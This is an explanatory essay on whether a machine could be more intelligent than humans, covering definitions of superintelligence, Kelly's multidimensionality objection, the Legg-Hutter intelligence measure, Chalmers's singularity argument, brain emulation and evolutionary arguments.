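# Can a machine be more intelligent than humans?

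## What would it mean for a machine to be more intelligent than a human?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people, such as reasoning, planning, learning and using language. Since the field began, people inside and outside it have disagreed about whether such a machine could become more intelligent than its makers. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, wrote that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this passage in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019).

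The main argument on Turing's side is that intelligence already exists in brains, and that people can discover how it works and will survive the discovery long enough to use it. Objections have come from philosophy, mathematical logic and the history of invention. Some critics deny that a machine more intelligent than humans could exist, while others grant that it could but doubt that humans will ever build one. Whether we would survive building one is a third question, and answering any of the three does not settle the others.

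A more basic complaint is that the phrase "more intelligent than a human" doesn't mean anything, which would make the rest of the dispute meaningless too.

### Two senses of "possible"

Something is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. It is possible in practice if people can achieve it with the knowledge, time and resources they can obtain. For example, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table of ready-made answers. Logic doesn't forbid such a machine, but the AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the table would have to be so large that the machine might be impossible in practice.

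People sometimes confuse whether superhuman machines will be built soon with whether they are possible at all. Russell cites *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report from the AI100 organisation, which dismissed superhuman robots as not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Whether they are on the horizon depends on funding, know-how and time, but they are impossible only if logic or physics rules them out. Russell asks what evidence anyone could have that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain, and he found none in the report. Slow progress in the laboratory would not be such evidence, because it bears only on what people can build and when.

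The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligent machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the worry is premature, which could be true even if such machines are possible.

### More intelligent than whom?

Even for a single task with an agreed way of scoring it, "better than humans" can mean several things. *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, distinguishes four grades of performance. A machine is par-human in a domain if it performs about as well as most people, weakly superhuman if it beats everybody most of the time and most people all of the time, and strongly superhuman if it beats everybody by a significant margin. It is optimal if nothing could do better. This last grade is included because some tasks have a ceiling. Two players who both know what they are doing will always draw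 at noughts and crosses, however intelligent one of them is.

The answer also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, or human-level AI) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything people do. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field, working on one problem for ten years. The machine would have to beat them reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

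They also specify that the experts have only the technology of 2010. People with better tools can do more, so without a fixed date the human standard would keep rising as technology improved. In the extreme case, humans could match any machine at any task by building the machine and asking it for the answer.

There are many levels of ability between that of the median person and that of a whole research field. A system that worked at expert level in every subject, but above it in none, would have a wider range than anyone alive, because nobody is an expert in contract law, virology and bridge design all at once. Genewein and colleagues think such a system would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, though short of the kind they define.

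Two older definitions recur throughout the literature. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that surpasses by a wide margin "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Wikipedia).

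These similar definitions differ in two important ways. First, Good allows no exceptions. Read literally, his definition excludes every possible machine, because none could surpass a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Bostrom's "virtually all" and "of interest" allow such exceptions. Second, Good clearly compares the machine with one person at a time, while Bostrom's "humans" could mean individuals or groups. A machine could surpass every individual who ever lived at every activity where that is possible, and still be outperformed by a well-run laboratory of a thousand people.

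### Performance and consciousness

Neither definition mentions consciousness. Many readers feel that this omits something important, and that a machine without an inner life could only imitate intelligence.

The best-known argument of this kind is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching strings of Chinese characters to other strings. He receives questions in Chinese and follows the rules to produce answers that could pass for a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so it understands nothing either, however well it answers. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects what a system can do, a broad enough test of performance will detect it. If it has no such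 effect, its absence is of no practical concern, and they are not sure how one would define such understanding. Even if Searle is right about understanding, his argument doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms people, because he assumes from the start that the room answers well.

The comparison should be about performance because the hopes and fears in the dispute depend on it. A machine that can prove theorems, design weapons or plan campaigns better than any person will affect the world whether or not it is conscious. Consciousness matters a great deal to other questions, such as whether switching off a machine could wrong it, but a machine might have either consciousness or intelligence without the other.

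### Is the comparison meaningless?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He says people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the low end, a genius at the high end, and room above the genius for something far more intelligent. He invites readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says nobody has evidence for any such ranking. According to Kelly, zoologists find many kinds of cognition, each with its own scale, in different mixtures in different species. He says a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, although it is unintelligent in most other respects.

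Kelly also argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does a bit of everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would, as with a Swiss army knife. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, he says, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task that person does.

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, had reached a related view by studying brains. The law in the title of *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". A procedure that is quick and accurate about faces, for example, gets its speed from assumptions that hold for faces but fail elsewhere. Evolution got round this by combining many specialized programs, which Tooby calls idiot savants, in one brain.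 One handles spatial relations, another contagion, another the mechanics of objects and so on, and further machinery determines which to rely on when. That machinery is hard to get right. For example, when Tooby once climbed halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, his terror of falling and his need to reach safety called for opposite actions.

Tooby draws a weaker conclusion from his law than Kelly might want. He says that he is himself a machine that thinks, so such machines are possible. If the human mind is a collection of specialized programs, then the law allows for collections at least as good as ours, and it doesn't limit how many programs a collection can contain. He says that evolution has explored only a tiny subset of the possible programs, and he looks forward to people building others. But he rules out both a master algorithm for general intelligence and an intelligence that emerges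 just from adding enough hardware. His claim about hardware fits less well with what has happened since. According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers have been able to predict quite well, at least over a limited range, how much AI systems improve with more computing power. They also say that a system's abilities may be very uneven compared with a human's, which is closer to what Tooby would have expected.

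Kelly calls the comparison meaningless but then makes it himself. Artificial minds will exceed us in many dimensions, he writes, but "no one entity will do all we do better". This forecast is intelligible and could turn out to be false. A machine that proved it false would be smarter than humans in a sense that Kelly has helped to define. So the trade-off argument, if it works, shows that such a machine will not exist, but it cannot also show that the description of one is meaningless.

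Russell also says that a machine could exceed human capabilities in all the relevant dimensions, which would make it smarter than a human even by Kelly's strict standards. But he does not think a machine needs to meet those standards. He notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, and short-term memory is an important part of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" is a meaningless concept too. Russell says this would be little comfort to chimpanzees, which survive because humans let them.

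The example is a good one, although humans dominate chimpanzees partly through numbers, hands, and thousands of years of accumulated culture, so the power of our species is an imperfect measure of one human's intelligence. But this doesn't save Kelly's argument. Very few people would deny that humans are in some sense more intelligent than chimpanzees, and that sense doesn't require humans to be better on every dimension.

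*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day, parodies arguments that machines cannot be more intelligent than humans by offering seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One proof applies Kelly's argument about intelligence to size. "Human-level largeness" could refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and any machine will exceed humans on some and fall short on others, so on this reasoning the prediction of a larger-than-human machine is not even wrong. In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues concede that lamp posts appear to exceed human size in narrow dimensions, but insist that the debate is about a more general notion of largeness. Another proof is that a machine can never be larger than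 the same machine plus a human. The paper also describes a "hard problem of largeness", which concerns the deeper, non-physical sense in which a person can be larger than life and no machine will ever *truly* be large.

The joke works because size has many measures, which disagree about lamp posts, and yet a cargo ship is still larger than a person. So having many measures doesn't by itself rule out comparison. But the parody doesn't show whether measures of a machine's abilities would agree as measures of a ship's size do. Among people they agree fairly well. Legg and Hutter report wide agreement that the standard intelligence tests, properly used, all measure approximately the same thing, which is why a single IQ figure is useful. This need not hold for machines. They remark that a program made up only of special routines for number sequences, shape puzzles and verbal analogies might earn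 a respectable IQ and be next to useless at anything else.

Much of Kelly's objection therefore stands. Russell himself says it is quite meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, with that of Google's search engine. When each of two minds is better at some things, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. A machine also doesn't reach "human level" at a single moment. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives, because it will have passed the median person long before at the tasks that are easy for it and only just caught up at the rest. Anyone who says a machine is more intelligent than a human has to specify which tasks and which humans they mean.

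### A single scale for every mind

Legg and Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus. Legg and Hutter then turned it into a formula that gives every agent, human or mechanical, a number.

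An agent repeatedly sends actions to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward each time. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to say "one" every time, which succeeds in half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Chess can be described in the same way, and with a little imagination so can almost any other game, puzzle or test. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, and write V for the total reward an agent can expect in a given environment.

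To get from many values of V to one number, somebody has to decide how much each environment counts. They cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many. Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its simplicity. They take K to be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and they halve the weight for every extra bit. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, since a very short program can print it, while a trillion random digits have an enormous one. The intelligence of an agent π is then

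Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that is computable, meaning that a general-purpose computer could carry it out step by step.

They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on it. A sensible person asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the next.

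Some of the results agree with common sense. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it does well in only one of infinitely many environments. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected return. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter do not know how humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wonder whether our score would be very high compared with some learning algorithms.

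The trouble is in the weights. Take a world with only three environments, whose shortest descriptions are one, two and three bits long, and two agents with these scores:

| Environment | Shortest description | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Agent A scores 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.1125, or about 0.44. Agent B scores 0.35 + 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.50, so B is more intelligent by this measure. But the length of a description depends on the programming language used to write it. In another language, the third environment might take one bit to describe and the first might take three. Their weights would then swap, and A would score 0.70 and B 0.39, making A more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

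A mathematical theorem limits the effect of changing the language, but not tightly enough to guarantee the same ranking. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so a change of language never lengthens a shortest description by more than the length of that program. A fixed number of bits is harmless for many purposes, but here the bits are in an exponent, so each one can double or halve a weight. Two bits were enough to reverse the ranking in the toy case, and a real translator would be far longer.

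Legg and Hutter conceded that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the choice of language, but expected the effect to be minor for very capable machines as long as the language was simple. Eight years later Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be when the language is not simple. They constructed an environment in which one first move brings full reward forever and any other brings none, then chose a language that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. With similar constructions they could place AIXI near the bottom of the scale, and any computable agent, even one that does nothing, near the top. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless somebody can single out a natural language.

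Leike and Hutter consider the languages in their own proofs unnatural, and most people would agree. But nobody has found a way to define what makes a language natural. One could require a short translator to and from some standard language, but that would require choosing the standard.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that an agent's score under the formula depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in fewer than 100 bits, though nearly all environments need more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) makes the comment most relevant to Kelly's objection, which is that putting weights on environments at all assumes that performances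 in them can be compared and added up. Kelly denies that they can. The formula therefore can't be used to refute him, because Legg and Hutter had to assume the disputed point to write it.

The weights do not matter when one agent beats the others in every environment. A third agent, C, that scored 0.8, 0.95 and 0.95 in the three environments would beat A and B in each, so it would rank first under any positive weights. A pluralist who refuses to add up the scores could still conclude that C is ahead.

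Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any agent, however foolish, they can construct an environment that rewards it forever and punishes its rival from the point where their behaviour differs. So no machine will be better than a human at everything, and by the same proof no human is better than a chimpanzee or a thermostat at everything.

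Nobody in the dispute requires a machine to win in environments rigged against it. Bostrom's definition covers "virtually all" domains "of interest". Genewein and colleagues, who use the Legg-Hutter score only as a guide to what general intelligence means, suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. One agent can be better than another at every task on such a list. If it is better at nearly every task, which is enough for "virtually all", the weights matter again, though much less. For example, if a machine scores 0.9 on ninety-nine of a hundred tasks and 0.4 on the last, and the best human team scores 0.5 on every task, the last task would have to carry more than four-fifths of the total weight for the humans to come out ahead.

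## Why think such a machine can be built?

The main reason to think people could build a machine more intelligent than humans starts from the brain. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and consists of ordinary chemical elements, yet it can prove theorems and plan campaigns. If one piece of matter can do this, it is hard to see why no other could.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the feasibility argument has four premises:

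1. Human brains are intelligent.
2. Brains are physical systems, whose parts obey physical laws.
3. Other matter can reproduce whatever it is that brains do to be intelligent.
4. People can find out how brains do it, or find another route to the same result.

The conclusion is that people can build an intelligent machine.

If the first three premises are true, such a machine is possible in principle, because the brain is an existence proof. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared this to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. But people watched birds for thousands of years before they could fly themselves, so an existence proof is little help in predicting when anyone will succeed. Similarly, the Sun shows that nuclear fusion can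 release enormous amounts of energy, but no fusion reactor powers a city yet. Whether people can build such a machine in practice depends on the fourth premise.

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a 2015 essay for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Christof Koch saw no principle that would prevent a machine from being more intelligent than any person alive. But he thought nobody could say when that would happen, because we don't understand what we mean by intelligence.

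Different opponents reject different premises. Almost nobody denies that brains are intelligent, though some critics, like Kelly, doubt that "intelligence" names a single thing. Dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, deny that a brain's physical parts account for everything a person does. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that a computer can reproduce what brains do. Searle and Block think a machine could reproduce all the behaviour and still have no mind. Opponents of the fourth premise include those who think no mind can understand itself, and the computer scientist Mark Humphrys, who thinks intelligent machines are possible but that the practical obstacles will defeat us. That premise also holds only if whoever finds out how intelligence works survives long enough to use the discovery.

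### Chalmers's three steps

The conclusion of the feasibility argument is only that the machine would be intelligent, not that it would be more intelligent than us. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades. In 2010 he guessed that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

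The feasibility argument supports the claim that there will be AI. For the step to AI+, Chalmers argues that people will probably make the first AI by a method they can extend. Almost every program ever written could be improved, and someone who has found a learning algorithm that produces a human-level machine can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction, the current way of making human-level intelligence, can't be extended like this, because having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. The last step, to AI++, depends on Good's idea that more intelligent designers will design still more intelligent successors.

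The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the most determined critics of Chalmers's conclusion, disputes this last step in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He thinks it should be uncontroversial that machines will not rapidly improve themselves to the point of being vastly more intelligent than we are. But he does not challenge the feasibility argument, and grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence.

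All three of Chalmers's steps include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, such as people losing interest in building such machines or governments forbidding it. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely.

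Chalmers limits what counts as a defeater, so his proviso doesn't reduce the prediction to "it will happen unless it doesn't." A worldwide ban on AI research would count, and it wouldn't refute his argument, because people would still have the capacity to build the machine. But he would be wrong if people turned out not to be clever enough to build one, because that doesn't count as a defeater. He is therefore arguing that we are able to build such a machine, and he leaves open whether we will.

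### Are brains physical systems?

The main support for the second premise comes from biology. Every organ whose workings we understand is a system of parts that obey physical laws, and Chalmers sees no sign that the brain is an exception.

In *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* (2025), Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that impressive things regularly turn out to consist of unimpressive parts. They compare people who think a machine could never be truly intelligent to the vitalists, who believed that living matter needs a special force that ordinary chemistry lacks. In 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, without using anything alive, and textbooks still present this as the first time chemistry duplicated a product of life. Decades later, the physicist Lord Kelvin still wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond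 the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Kelvin had never seen an image of DNA, and he knew nothing of the sliding fibres that contract a muscle. Yudkowsky and Soares say that he mistook his ignorance for a feature of living things, and that people who find intelligence mysterious are now making the same mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that some historians think the synthesis of urea played only a small part in the decline of vitalism, despite what textbooks suggest. A list of mysteries that science has solved also makes science look more successful than it is, because it leaves out the unsolved ones, such as why brain activity should feel like anything. Still, the list is long, and nobody has produced a similar list of bodily processes that turned out to depend on something beyond physics.

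The comparison with vitalism supports the fourth premise much less well. Yudkowsky and Soares go from saying that intelligence is "doable in physical principle" to saying that engineers can probably eventually invent a machine that has it. Chemists won the argument about whether life is chemistry, but nearly two centuries after Wöhler, nobody can make a mouse out of chemicals.

Dualists reject the second premise, but only one form of dualism threatens the argument. If consciousness is non-physical but has no effect on what the body does, physical processes in the brain still account for every theorem anyone has proved, and other matter might do the same. To block the argument, a dualist has to claim, as Descartes did, that a non-physical mind steers the brain and that we couldn't do without its help. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence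 for this stronger version. He also notes that people might be able to emulate or create even a non-physical process. He does not think the question is entirely settled, because so little is known about the brain and consciousness.

Even if the Cartesian is right, it follows only that we can't cite brains as proof that matter can be intelligent. A purely physical machine might still outperform us by some method that brains don't use, and we would have to try building one to find out.

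### Could other matter do the same?

Human brains are intelligent even though no single neuron or carbon atom in them understands anything. People often resist the third premise because a transistor is a switch, which understands nothing, and they conclude that no number of switches could understand anything either. The same reasoning would imply that human brains aren't intelligent, so it must be unsound.

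An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something we know to be false. We know that human brains are intelligent, so if an objection to intelligent machines applies equally well to brains, something is wrong with it, even if nobody can say exactly what. Many objections have this problem. Some people say that a machine can't be intelligent because it only does what its construction and inputs make it do, but if brains are physical, the same is true of them. Others say that a process without understanding could never produce a mind, but evolution has no understanding and it produced human minds.

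The check doesn't refute an objection that identifies a relevant difference between brains and machines. Cartesian dualists raise such an objection, as does Penrose, who thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Lucas argues from a theorem of mathematical logic that human minds are more sophisticated than any machine. Dreyfus argued that the brain doesn't work by following rules for manipulating symbols, as the AI programs of his day did.

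Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need the machine to be a computer. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanism but thinks it isn't algorithmic. If he is right, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain. Dreyfus also allows that the brain may work by processes below the level of symbols, such as those in a network of simple connected units, and engineers can build such networks too.

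This reply saves the third premise, which refers only to "other matter". But nearly everyone now trying to build intelligent machines uses digital computers. If Penrose were right, they would be using the wrong equipment, and the existence of brains would give them no reason to expect success. Dreyfus's point is a weaker objection to their work, because today's leading AI systems are networks of simple connected units that run on ordinary digital hardware.

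Chalmers answers Searle and Block by stipulating that he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. He thinks a machine that copied the brain's internal organisation would also have a mind, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

### Copying a brain

If brains are physical and other matter can do what they do, an obvious but laborious way to build an intelligent machine is to copy a brain. In his emulation argument, Chalmers claims that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we do, there will be AI. He uses "emulate" to mean simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

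The weak point is the claim that we will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports it partly by saying that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and so could simulate anything made of them. That may be true in principle, but any emulation people actually build will have to leave out most of the physics and represent neurons, their connections and perhaps some of their chemistry. Nobody yet knows how much it can leave out.

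According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, whole-brain emulation requires researchers to record a brain's activity, map its structure, and then run a model of it connected to a body. All three have advanced a great deal since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for the field. But no method can yet record every individual signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Most wiring maps also lack information about the molecules at each connection, which a modeller needs in order to know what the connection does.

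The cost of mapping a brain's wiring is falling quickly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Having people check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. The essay's author thinks new methods of staining, enlarging and automatically tracing brain tissue could bring the total down to about $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. If the cost per neuron stayed the same, a map of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost over $120 billion. The author found brain emulation absurd in 2023 but, after a year of researching it, now expects a human brain to run on a computer within a few decades.

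The most advanced attempts so far involve flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a complete fruit-fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body, which produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* points out that the brain model builds on a 2024 *Nature* paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. The connection to the body was new, but Eon had not released it. After another fly wiring map came out later in the year, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) examined these in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most of them did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title could play only the one track its maker had trained it on, and made little use of what it saw.

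In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading such demonstrations can be. They connected the wiring map of a nematode worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. Between the two they put an artificial neural network, trained to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. They call this result biologically meaningless, because the trained network could produce convincing walking even with the wrong animal's brain attached.

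Lifelike behaviour therefore isn't enough to show that someone has emulated a brain. But the example gives some support to the fourth premise, which also allows for a route other than emulation. Training produced realistic walking without reproducing the fly's nervous system at all. Walking is very different from reasoning, but this shows that engineers can sometimes get the behaviour they want without copying the mechanism that produces it in nature.

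Emulation also has a limit that other methods may not share. A perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original, so Chalmers concludes that emulation can't reach AI+ by itself. It might still help by letting researchers run copies faster, in large groups, or with modifications, which is hard to do with people.

### What evolution managed without thinking

The other route that Chalmers discusses is evolution, which produced human-level intelligence with no intelligence or foresight of its own. People have both, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had used the same idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he remarked that evolution produced greater intelligence without thinking about it.

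Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first is that engineers could repeat what evolution did by simulating it on a computer. The second is that if a blind process produced a design for intelligence, such designs can't be very hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by some method.

The trouble with repeating evolution is the amount of computing it would take. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that there are 10¹⁹ insects in the world. They give each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly and multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations to simulate one second of activity. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would also have to run a billion times faster than life. The total is 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹, or 10³⁷ calculations per second. Varying the detail of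 the neuron model gives them a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, though their inputs seem to put the bottom of the range nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10¹⁶. Computers were then becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would have added about fifteen zeros, only just enough to reach 10³¹.

Engineers could certainly be more efficient than nature. They wouldn't have to evolve a digestive or immune system, and they could select for intelligence directly, which nature rarely does. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would save a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and they doubt it would be enough.

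The remaining argument is that intelligence can't be very hard to find. Even if evolution found it without much difficulty, it doesn't follow that engineers will find it too, unless they are good at this sort of problem, and evolution provides no evidence that they are. The argument also assumes that evolution did find it without much difficulty. The only evidence offered is that evolution succeeded on Earth, and there is a reason to distrust that evidence.

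### The planets where nobody is looking

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. Under Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligent life, by extraordinary luck. Under both hypotheses, everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, we may learn nothing from our own existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

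Whether it really tells us nothing depends on an unsettled problem in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, but nobody can see into the other rooms. You then learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

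According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers of your kind. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Once you see that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, because you were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads and had only a 1 per cent chance of it if the coin landed tails. If you also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Tails then starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because it would create a hundred times as many people, and seeing your room number brings the odds back to even.

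Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, finding that intelligence evolved on your planet is no evidence about how hard it is to evolve, at least if your kind is "evolved intelligent beings". All such beings find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however unlikely it was. Adding the Self-Indication Assumption makes Non-hard Intelligence far more probable, because it implies 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Even if biologists had found evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival, someone who accepted the Self-Indication Assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence was false. Many people would regard that as a reason to doubt the assumption.

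Intelligence in other animals is evidence that avoids the selection effect. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved once on their planet, among their own ancestors, but they needn't find that anything like it evolved twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants seem to be about as clever as the great apes. So evolution can get from a very simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

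The evidence doesn't cover every step in the evolution of human intelligence. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been a fluke. Crow brains may work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't be scaled up into a lawyer. No other animal has reached our level, although this might be because the first species to reach it takes over the planet and drives its rivals extinct.

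The timing of evolution provides another clue. The economist Robin Hanson imagined a burglar who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, the hardest of which would take a hundred hours on average. Almost every attempt fails, and we only hear about the successes. In those, the hard locks all take about the same time, however hard they are, because each had to open quickly for the attempt to succeed. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as each hard lock took. So if plenty of the hour is left, there can't have been many hard locks.

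Evolution took about four and a half billion years to produce us, and the Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion. Hanson calculated that, if intelligence required seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the Earth-like planets that produced it would have done so this early. With hundreds of hard steps, it would almost always appear just before the planet became uninhabitable. By similar reasoning, at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each was, and a single step could still have had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The timing also suggests that intelligence is not very easy to evolve, because otherwise we would expect it to have appeared much sooner.

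Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely. That seems fair, and the effect weakens the overall case for feasibility even less, because it matters only to people who take evolution's success as a sign that the search is easy. Brains exist, so intelligent matter is possible however lucky evolution was. Luck doesn't affect the emulation route either, because someone copying a brain doesn't have to repeat the search that produced it.

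### Possible, but it won't happen

Mark Humphrys accepts nearly all of this and still rejects the conclusion. In a Cambridge talk titled *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, Humphrys (1997) agrees that a machine could have a mind, but he thinks this won't happen because the planet is full.

In a second talk, *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science*, Humphrys (2000) says that people aren't very intelligent on their own, and that most of our intelligence is in our culture, in other people, and in our books and machines. Our ancestors had two million years of "peace and quiet" in which to develop languages and societies by trial and error, and most of those societies failed. In his view, millions of intelligent machines would have to go through something similar, and we have nowhere to put them. He expected the project to progress from insects to dogs and then fail somewhere around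 *Homo erectus*. Programs for restricted tasks such as chess would keep improving, but they would still lack common sense.

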